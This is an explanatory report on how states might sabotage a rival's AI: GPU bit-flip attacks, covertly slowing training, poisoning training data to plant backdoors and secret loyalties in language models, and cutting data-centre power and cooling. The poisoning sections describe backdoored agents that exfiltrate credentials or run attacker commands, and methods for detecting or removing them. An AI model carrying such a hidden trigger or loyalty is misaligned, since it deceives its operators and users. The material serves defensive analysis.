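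The timing and location of an error can matter more than its size. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm. A saboteur could choose when to introduce an error, whereas a faulty chip produces them at random. An error near the end of training is the most likely to survive in the finished model, but it is also the easiest to repair, because the developer can go back to a recent checkpoint.

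### Flipping bits in a chip's memory

Researchers have also caused memory errors on purpose, using a method called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of memory over and over can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A program can use this to change data that it has no permission to change.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of accelerator most AI models run on. The researchers used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, with error correction switched off. The researchers found only eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested. They used four of those bits against five trained image-recognition models.

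| Flipped bit | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit of the exponent (first case) | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Top bit of the exponent (second case) | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lower digits (first case) | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Lower digits (second case) | 71.26% | 71.24% |

A 16-bit floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale. Flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Changing one weight this way was enough to reduce a model to guessing. The figures are the worst of 50 attempts for each model, though eight attempts were usually enough to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy.

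Language models can be just as fragile. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an experiment in which flipping three bits cut the accuracy of a compressed version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3 per cent to zero, and *TFL* (2026) cites another in which flipping a single bit crippled models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. But a model that gets everything wrong is easy to notice. In *SilentStriker* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues came closer to a hidden failure by choosing bits that made a language model worse at its tasks while its answers still read naturally. All these experiments attacked finished models. During training, a flipped bit that made a weight extremely large would probably cause a jump in the loss, and the engineers would go back to an earlier checkpoint.

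Attacks on memory have improved quickly. Nvidia's recommended defence is error correction, which stores extra bits so that the chip can repair a single flipped bit in each small block. By September 2026, this was no longer enough on workstation cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack, and up to 377,000 on a related card. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. Two usually crash the card, which happened about once an hour with error correction on, but three can get past the correction. The team used such errors to take control of the computer with error correction switched on.

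None of these attacks has yet worked on the chips that train the largest models. Those chips use a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory, and the GPUHammer team found no bit flips on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that has it. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes another attack on the A6000, confirms that nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on this memory by May 2026. The attacker also has to run code on the victim's own card. That is plausible for rented cards that several customers share, but developers don't normally let strangers use their training clusters. An intruder in one would probably have easier ways to change a weight. For now, bit flips are a greater threat to inference on shared workstation cards than to a large training run.

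### A week lost to slow chips

A saboteur could slow the chips down without corrupting their results. Suppose that a developer plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and that malware secretly slows them by 8 per cent. The run now takes 90 ÷ 0.92 = 97.8 days, so it finishes about 7.8 days late and uses nearly 19 million extra chip-hours. If the developer still stops on day 90, the model gets 8 per cent less training than planned.

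Whether anyone would notice a slowdown depends partly on how much training speed normally varies. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta described daily swings of 1 to 2 per cent, caused by midday heat. A sudden drop of 8 per cent would stand out against that. But Meta said only that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time, and that failures and other interruptions took up the rest. A saboteur who caused a few extra crashes a week might hide much of the lost time among those interruptions.

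A slowdown present from the first day would be harder to spot because engineers would have no earlier speed to compare it with. Legitimate settings can slow a system just as much. GPUHammer found that switching on error correction slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent. Engineers who find a new cluster running 8 per cent slower than expected have many innocent explanations to rule out before they think of sabotage.

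They would probably look for the cause, though, because at this scale 8 per cent is worth a great deal of money. Chips in a large run usually work in step, so a few slow ones can hold up all the others. A saboteur could therefore slow the whole run by infecting a few machines, but engineers who timed each machine separately would soon find them. Slowing every machine equally would remove the difference between infected and clean machines, as fast16 did by infecting the whole network. The engineers could still test a chip outside the cluster.

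### How engineers might catch it

Developers already have several ways to detect errors, built mostly to catch accidental ones. The loss curve reveals severe failures, but Ma and colleagues found that it can look perfect while a machine makes constant small mistakes. They also found that checksums, short calculations that test whether a larger one came out right, did not reliably catch the faults. They recommend instead that a spare group of chips redo the calculations of a different group at each step and compare the gradients. Google used standby machines in a similar way for Gemini.

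Checking everything this way would double the computation needed for the run, so researchers look for methods that need less. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that detects suspicious updates to the weights and repeats the latest step when it finds one. The method worked well on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (weights).

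Malware is harder to detect than a faulty chip. Comparing two chips' results is a good way to find faults because chips seldom fail in exactly the same way, but malware could make both return the same wrong answer. It could also behave correctly whenever it detected a test, much as fast16 left simulations alone unless they involved high explosives. The comparison would be more useful between computers with separate software and administrators. Even then, uninfected computers can disagree in the last few digits if they add the same numbers in a different order. Ma and colleagues had to use special software to remove such differences.

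Checkpoints limit the damage only if the developer can work out when the errors began. If errors start on day 10 and nobody notices until day 60, the last clean checkpoint is 50 days old. A developer that has kept only recent checkpoints might have to start again.

Evaluations are probably the hardest obstacle for a saboteur. Developers test a model throughout training and can estimate from smaller runs how good it should be. The engineers whom fast16 deceived had no working bomb to compare their simulations with, whereas an AI developer has earlier models and can try out the new one. A large shortfall would prompt an investigation, but a shortfall of 1 or 2 per cent might not, because nobody knows exactly how well a new model would have done without interference. Errors as small as those from most faulty chips seem to do little harm, but larger ones are more likely to be noticed.

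No published experiment appears to have deliberately sabotaged a training run as large as those used for the leading models. Ma and colleagues trained each model on a single machine, while Meta used 16,000 chips for the largest Llama 3 model. Ma and colleagues' results may overstate the danger from one faulty machine, because a large run averages the gradients from many machines and so dilutes the errors from any one of them. Averaging would not dilute the error if malware introduced the same one on every machine.

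## Can a rival be made to train a corrupted model?

A state could poison a rival's training data so that the rival itself trains a corrupted model. The rival's computers would work normally and contain no malware. Researchers have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a simple hidden behaviour in small and medium-sized models, but nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can plant a useful one in a leading model. The largest known attempt to influence models from outside, by a pro-Russian publishing network, appears to have had little effect through training.

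Developers train a language model in two main stages, and an attacker can target either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use a far smaller collection of examples and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests.

### Four ways in

Planting text on the public web requires no access to the developer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes the cost of such attacks as low. But the attacker cannot control whether the developer collects the text or filters it out.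 Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, call this approach "spray and pray".

Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker would usually need someone inside the developer or one of its suppliers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, which a state might infiltrate, though few researchers have studied how feasible that is. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully than web text because developers expect attacks from the public internet and underestimate insider attacks. Ratings from ordinary users are a partial exception to the need for an insider, since anyone with an account can supply them.

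An insider at the developer could do much more. Someone who can read the filters can choose poisoned data that will pass them, and someone with access to the weights could replace the whole model with a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude changes to the weights, which are easy to spot. To prevent a swap, they recommend signing each checkpoint cryptographically, so that staff can verify the model in use is the one they approved.

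A state could also train a model with hidden behaviour, publish its weights and wait for others to build on it. The state would control all of the training and could test the result thoroughly, but the rival would have to choose that model. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates the danger with an open-weight agent that behaves normally until the system date is 2026, then sends out login credentials while giving the user the same reply as before. Distillation carries a similar risk because the copied model's owner can spoil its answers, as US agencies have advised American developers to do.

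### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through ordinary text. Each poisoned document paired a trigger (a fixed string of characters) with gibberish.

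With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed.

Larger models train on more text, roughly 20 tokens for each parameter, so the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of it. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% |
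| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% |

The largest model saw about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor worked just as well. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean text, so more clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn.

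The planted behaviour was about as simple as possible. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, and a saboteur who achieved the same result could do no more than type the trigger and make a chatbot babble. In a separate experiment, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They didn't test whether either behaviour would survive post-training. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites the near-constant number of poisoned documents as evidence that poisoning is a low-cost way to sabotage a rival, which is a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

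Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean post-training data.

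The backdoor survived. In the largest model, a trigger made of ordinary text that might occur in the victim's own files worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. A rare string that the attacker would have to smuggle in worked on 10.5 per cent. Both figures overstate the attacker's chance of success on a single run, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the command even once. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

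However, these experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Training a model to take a harmful action, and making that behaviour last, seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish.

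The ordinary-text trigger again worked better in a larger model, succeeding on 13.1 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9 per cent in the middle one. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but those are orders of magnitude larger and nobody has tested them. How hard it would be to attack one depends largely on whether this kind of backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne use the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the attacker needed 0.1 per cent of that, it would have to plant 100 billion tokens, as much text as Hu and colleagues used to train an entire model. If 500,000 documents were enough for a model of any size, a government could easily write them.

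### From a worse model to a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne describe a range of things an attacker might plant in a model. The simplest is general degradation, which makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Developers would probably notice it in their performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne also consider such attacks unlikely for now, because AI is not yet essential to weapons development, though they expect that to change.

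An attacker could also give a model a systematic political bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. The bias would appear in many answers, so evaluators could find it by asking enough political questions. Removing it might be harder than finding it, because developers struggle to trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens.

A triggered backdoor is harder to find because it can stay dormant throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne judge that simple backdoors are already feasible. They open their report with an imagined case from 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent so that it adds subtle security flaws only to American software. When the developer discovers the backdoor nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe. Such an attack goes well beyond what researchers have achieved by poisoning pretraining data. Hu and colleagues planted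 one fixed command, and they list planting flaws tailored to each program as an open problem.

Banerjee and Aarne report one real-world backdoor. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that text then let users bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If the account is accurate, one person with no inside access planted a backdoor in a well-known model.

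The most extreme form of corruption is a secret loyalty, in which a model serves someone else's interests without its operators or users knowing. The most advanced kind needs no trigger, because the model works out for itself how to serve those interests in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation for this, but may soon acquire them. They also doubt that poisoned web text could shape a model precisely enough to create such a loyalty.

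Researchers have already trained models with narrower loyalties in the laboratory. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular person or group under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell them from normal ones. The agenda also describes a similar case in a commercial product, xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI called this unintended, and users discovered it quickly, but it had got past the company's own checks.

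### Finding and removing a backdoor

Research on removing backdoors often starts from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to produce harmful text on a cue such as the current year, and *SilentCall* recounts that the behaviour persisted through safety training. Because they planted the backdoors themselves, the paper was about how long a backdoor lasts and left open how an outsider would plant one.

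Later results are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in fine-tuning that a round of clean preference training disabled. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. Hu and colleagues used the same method on their poisoned agents with little effect, as the largest model's success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. The two experiments used different models and behaviours, but the contrast suggests that a backdoor learned in pretraining may be harder to remove.

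Developers can also use training designed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a method that improved removal even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. It also reviews simple probes of a model's internal activity that detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers who tested the probes had built the sleeper agents themselves, so a backdoor planted by a careful adversary might look different.

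In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in five. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six such models. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters.

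An auditor may not need the exact trigger, since a cluster of odd phrases would at least suggest where to look. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases closely related to one sleeper agent's trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor.

Developers can audit the training data as well as the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that data audits could detect the loyalties that questioning had missed. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. They recommend combining data audits with inspection of the model's internals. A government that buys access to a finished commercial model can usually do neither, and has to rely on the developer.

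### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to feed text to foreign models is a group of websites called Pravda, Russian for "truth". The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. That is one reason to think AI models are the intended audience. Another is that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, said in a speech to Russian officials there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

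In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested whether it was working by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. Both are analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. They identified the stories as disinformation in about 48 per cent, according to The Decoder, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

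Four later studies asked similar questions and got very different results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, tested four chatbots in April 2025. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims by a sanctioned Russian group, in a study summarised by InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that the mainstream press had barely covered. The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

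| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, both broad and obscure | 5% |
| Demos, via InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned group | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

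The choice of questions probably explains most of the spread. GDI looked for the worst case, and its figure includes answers that repeated a claim but cast doubt on it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in about a third of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about a fifth. Greene and Shapiro's questions were closer to what people normally ask, and the rate fell further for general questions about Ukraine. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing all of them. The paper's own sample was small, at 416 answers.

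More importantly, none of these figures measures data poisoning directly. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story can reach the user without entering the training data. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote of the network infiltrating "retrieved data". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found only 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, almost all in response to narrow questions that few reputable sources had covered. The study concludes that the chatbots lacked better sources, and that if the network had reshaped the models themselves, its influence would have appeared across a wider range of questions. GDI also describes this as a search problem.

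State propaganda in training data can shape a model's answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one open training dataset, or 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents, matched text from state-coordinated media. The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter model further on such text. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

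But the Chinese government got this result by controlling what its own citizens can publish, and it cannot control the English-language web in the same way. Common Crawl, the public archive on which most developers draw, holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The network's 3.6 million articles are about 0.001 per cent of that. Dilution alone can't explain the network's weak effect, because Souly and colleagues succeeded with a smaller share. The difference may be that their trigger had no competition, while every false story about Ukraine competes with a mass of accurate reporting. If so, a saboteur would find it easier to train a model to respond to a string nobody uses than to change its output about a well-known war.

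Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, reports that nobody has uncovered an Iranian or North Korean effort comparable to Russia's. It suggests that Russia relies on this method because it has no globally competitive model of its own.

### Why an outsider struggles

The first obstacle is filtering, which developers can do by source or by content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. They knew of no earlier developer that had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. But *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. GDI found the same problem with live search. Excluding 191 sites almost entirely removed them from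 Claude's results, with no clear change in how often its answers agreed with the false claims.

To stop a small, targeted attack, a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If it caught 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne use a similar calculation to argue that filtering alone will not be enough. But the calculation assumes that the filter judges each document separately. If the 250,000 documents shared a website, a writing style or a strange phrase, a developer who noticed one of the documents might remove them all. The attacker can't see the filter, so can't know which features to avoid.

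Later training is less of a barrier than it once seemed, since Hu and colleagues, without tailoring the poison to any particular training recipe, created a backdoor that survived it. But they used small models and made sure the poison entered the training data. A real developer may also give extra weight to high-quality text late in pretraining, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor.

The attacker also gets very little feedback. It may have to wait many months for the rival to collect the text, train a model and release it. It can then try the trigger on a public chatbot, but not on a model that an army or intelligence agency keeps to itself. If nothing happens, it cannot tell whether the developer never collected the documents, filtered them out or trained the behaviour away. An attacker that only posts documents on the web lacks the kind of intelligence that the makers of fast16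 seem to have received about their victims.

Releasing a poisoned open model avoids most of these difficulties, but it gives the rival the weights to scan and leaves a file that investigators can trace to its publisher. Every developer collects text from the public web, so a state that planted a backdoor there would have to keep the documents out of its own models' training data. Anyone who discovered the trigger could also use it.

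## How could a data centre be shut down without a bomb?

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI can attack the electricity, cooling or remote controls that the chips depend on, without touching the models or their training data. Chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, which limits the damage, so most such attacks would probably cause an outage of hours or days. To keep a site idle for months, an attacker would have to break equipment that takes that long to replace. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has cut an AI data centre's power or cooling by hacking, but Russia has hacked power grids, which use similar control equipment.

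### What the chips depend on

Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over when the grid fails. The batteries last minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Power distribution units, which are in effect large power strips, divide the supply among the racks.

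Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, pumps push coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a second water circuit, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers.

Operational technology runs a data centre's machinery. Small industrial computers open valves and start backup equipment, and a building management system lets staff monitor and adjust everything from one place. An intruder who reached that system could change any setting that staff can.

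*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside each server that works independently of the server's operating system. Staff use it to check temperatures, update built-in software and turn the server off and on remotely. An intruder who took over the network linking these controllers could switch off many servers without touching the building's power supply.

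### The way in from outside

Few of these systems are directly on the internet, but many communicate with systems that are. Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published in July 2026, examined about 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centres. Of 174,577 power, cooling and other infrastructure devices, 993 were directly exposed to the internet. (Claroty gives this as 0.4 per cent, but its own figures work out at nearly 0.6.) Another 32,157, or 18 per cent, communicated with a system that had a risky connection to the internet.

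| Equipment | Devices directly exposed | Share one step away |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 14 of 6,486 | 41% |
| Cooling and ventilation | 1 of 3,695 | 33% |
| Power monitoring | 0 of 29,954 | 20% |
| Building management | 266 of 39,335 | 14% |

An attacker would still have to break into the system in between, but the device itself may then be poorly defended. Claroty found that 83 per cent of the operational technology devices in its study used Modbus, an old industrial protocol with no basic authentication, so a device can't check who sent a command. Claroty sells protection for this equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its study covers large data centres in general and doesn't show how AI sites compare.

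Intruders can also get in through the office network, the remote connections that contractors use for maintenance, or flaws in the equipment itself. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* describes flaws that Claroty's researchers found in data-centre power and cooling equipment. According to OffSeq's *New research reveals vulnerabilities in data center equipment*, the flaws were in Trane cooling controllers and Vertiv UPS network cards, and both companies have released fixes. Operators still have to install the fixes, and Claroty found outdated built-in software on 40 per cent of building management devices.

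Attackers have shown an interest in backup power. In 2022, CISA warned that attackers were getting into UPS units connected to the internet, according to Neeve, another security vendor. In April 2026, the threat intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data centre and the power-equipment supplier Alpha Technologies. Killnet claimed access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks. Claroty reprints the group's screenshots and mentions stolen data, but doesn't report that the group switched anything off.

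### How fast a rack heats up

Suppose that the chillers fail while the pumps keep circulating the water. The temperature then rises at a rate given by:

warming per second = heat ÷ (mass of water × specific heat of water)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius, which for water is about 4,186 joules. A 100-kilowatt rack produces 100,000 joules of heat every second. If 100 kilograms of water absorb that heat, the water warms by 100,000 ÷ (100 × 4,186) = 0.24 degrees a second.

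| Rack | Water | Warming per second | Time to warm by 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 100 kg | 0.24°C | 84 seconds |
| 250 kW | 100 kg | 0.60°C | 33 seconds |
| 100 kW | 1,000 kg | 0.024°C | 14 minutes |

The calculation leaves out the metal in the rack, which would absorb some of the heat. The last row shows that more water gives the staff more time. Some designers therefore add a storage tank or wider loops of pipe, as ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes.

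If the pumps stop as well, most of that water stops cooling the chips because it no longer flows past them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a 25-kilogram block of computing equipment in space. It finds that if the block produces 5 kilowatts of heat, it warms by 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Moving the work to other machines takes too long to save the hardware, so the power has to go off within seconds.

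A single chip can overheat sooner than the equipment around it. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts the time for a high-power chip at under a second. Vertiv sells the backup power it recommends, but independent engineers at ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, are worried too. ASHRAE's request for research proposals, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, cites measurements in which liquid-cooled servers slowed down about 30 seconds after the flow stopped, whereas air-cooled servers respond over 5 to 10 minutes. Those liquid-cooled servers were rated at no more than 160 watts, and ASHRAE wants tests on chips that produce up to 1,000 watts each.

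ASHRAE also notes that chillers and pumps typically have no UPS, so when the grid fails, the batteries keep the chips running and producing heat while the cooling waits for the generators. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering firm Cundall, describes how water temperatures climb during this gap, within seconds at the densest sites. A brief interruption could therefore stop a new data centre even if an older one would keep running.

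### Why the usual result is an outage

Chips automatically slow down when they get too hot, and shut down if slowing isn't enough. This protection is normally built into the chip or server, so an intruder who controls only the building's systems can't turn it off. Overheated servers stop, but most should work again when the cooling returns.

Training runs tolerate a sudden shutdown fairly well because developers save checkpoints. If a developer saves one every hour, it loses at most an hour of computation, plus the time the site is down. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily or even hourly at the largest sites, so engineers are used to restarting. In *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*, Davis (2025), of the Uptime Institute, describes this tolerance as one reason operators accept liquid cooling with less spare equipment, which makes an outage more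 likely.

Inference customers would notice a shutdown at once. A company can move their requests to another site if it has spare chips there, but Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that companies have had few chances to practise this.

A cooling failure can force a data centre to turn off its servers. In an accident at a Microsoft data centre in Australia in August 2023, the chillers stopped and staff had to turn off servers to protect them. The disruption lasted three days. Schumacher and Ervin, writing for the trade site Data Center Post, suspect a cyberattack because the chillers all failed together and the pumps received no signal to restart. After its own review, Microsoft blamed a dip in the grid's voltage. A dip reaches every chiller at once, so the simultaneous failure is weak evidence of a cyberattack.

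Some attacks could do lasting damage. Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may lack the protection that chips have, and ASME notes that overheating can shorten the life of equipment. Claroty points out that spare pumps and UPS units may have the same flaw as the ones they replace, in which case they don't help much.

Power equipment is easier to destroy than a chip. In a 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending malicious commands to the circuit breakers that connected it to the grid. In September 2025, an accidental fire that began in UPS batteries at a South Korean government data centre knocked out hundreds of public services, some of them for weeks. Neither case involved a hostile state, but together they show that a fault in the power supply can do more damage than overheating a few chips.

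### What attacks on power grids show

The best evidence that states can attack this kind of equipment comes from Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers from Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They also interfered with the UPS units that supported the grid companies' computers. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Staff at a liquid-cooled data centre would have far less time to take over manually before the servers shut down.

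Sandworm caused another blackout in October 2022, this time by using the grid's own management software, while Russian missiles were hitting Ukrainian cities. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants argues that the same approach would work against AI clusters. For example, an intruder might feed false readings to the software that assigns work to chips, so that it overloads machines that are already hot. Pleasants is extrapolating from the grid attacks and gives no example of such an attack on an AI cluster.

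Other states have reached similar equipment with less effect. In November 2023, Iranian hackers took over a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the staff to run the system by hand, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The report also describes Volt Typhoon's ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water. Many large data centres buy their water from utilities with very few IT staff.

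Cutting the grid supply would not necessarily stop a data centre, because its backup generators are designed to take over. An attacker might do more harm by using the data centre to disrupt the grid. The American Security Project warns that someone who controlled the scheduling of computing work at one large site could make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. Data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern US and Texas grids, without any reported attack, and grid operators have changed their procedures as a result.

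The closest known case to a state disabling a data centre by hacking also comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russian military, energy and telecommunications organisations. This account comes from the attackers. It mainly concerns erased data, so it provides little evidence about attacks on power or cooling.

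### The $20,000 attack

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that an attack costing about $20,000 could idle a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published the report in April 2025. The Harris brothers worked on it for a year and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders. In November 2024, they visited one data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals, who looked for ways to attack it.

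One of the former soldiers estimated that someone with the right parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. Asked how long the repair would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." The published version redacts the component, the method and much of the explanation, so other engineers can't check either figure.

The published text doesn't show that this would be a cyberattack. Harris and Harris discuss it under physical security and call it a "strike", which suggests that the attacker would damage the component directly. They describe the weakness as easy to fix, and one of the former soldiers thought that cheap add-ons would block the least expensive versions of the attack. The claim is best read as a warning about one site in late 2024, based on two informed guesses, and it doesn't show that any hacker with $20,000 could shut down any data centre.

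Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers also learned of a real attack on an unnamed component, which would have knocked a major US technology company's data centre offline for months if it had worked. The TIME article does not name the company or the attacker.

The long repair time is more believable than the low price. Recovery time depends mainly on what has broken, and most past outages involved equipment that staff could restart or quickly replace. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) cites a five-hour Amazon outage in 2021 that was caused by faulty network devices and cost the company $34 million in revenue.

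| Event | What failed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud outage, 2021 | Network devices | 5 hours (Lee) |
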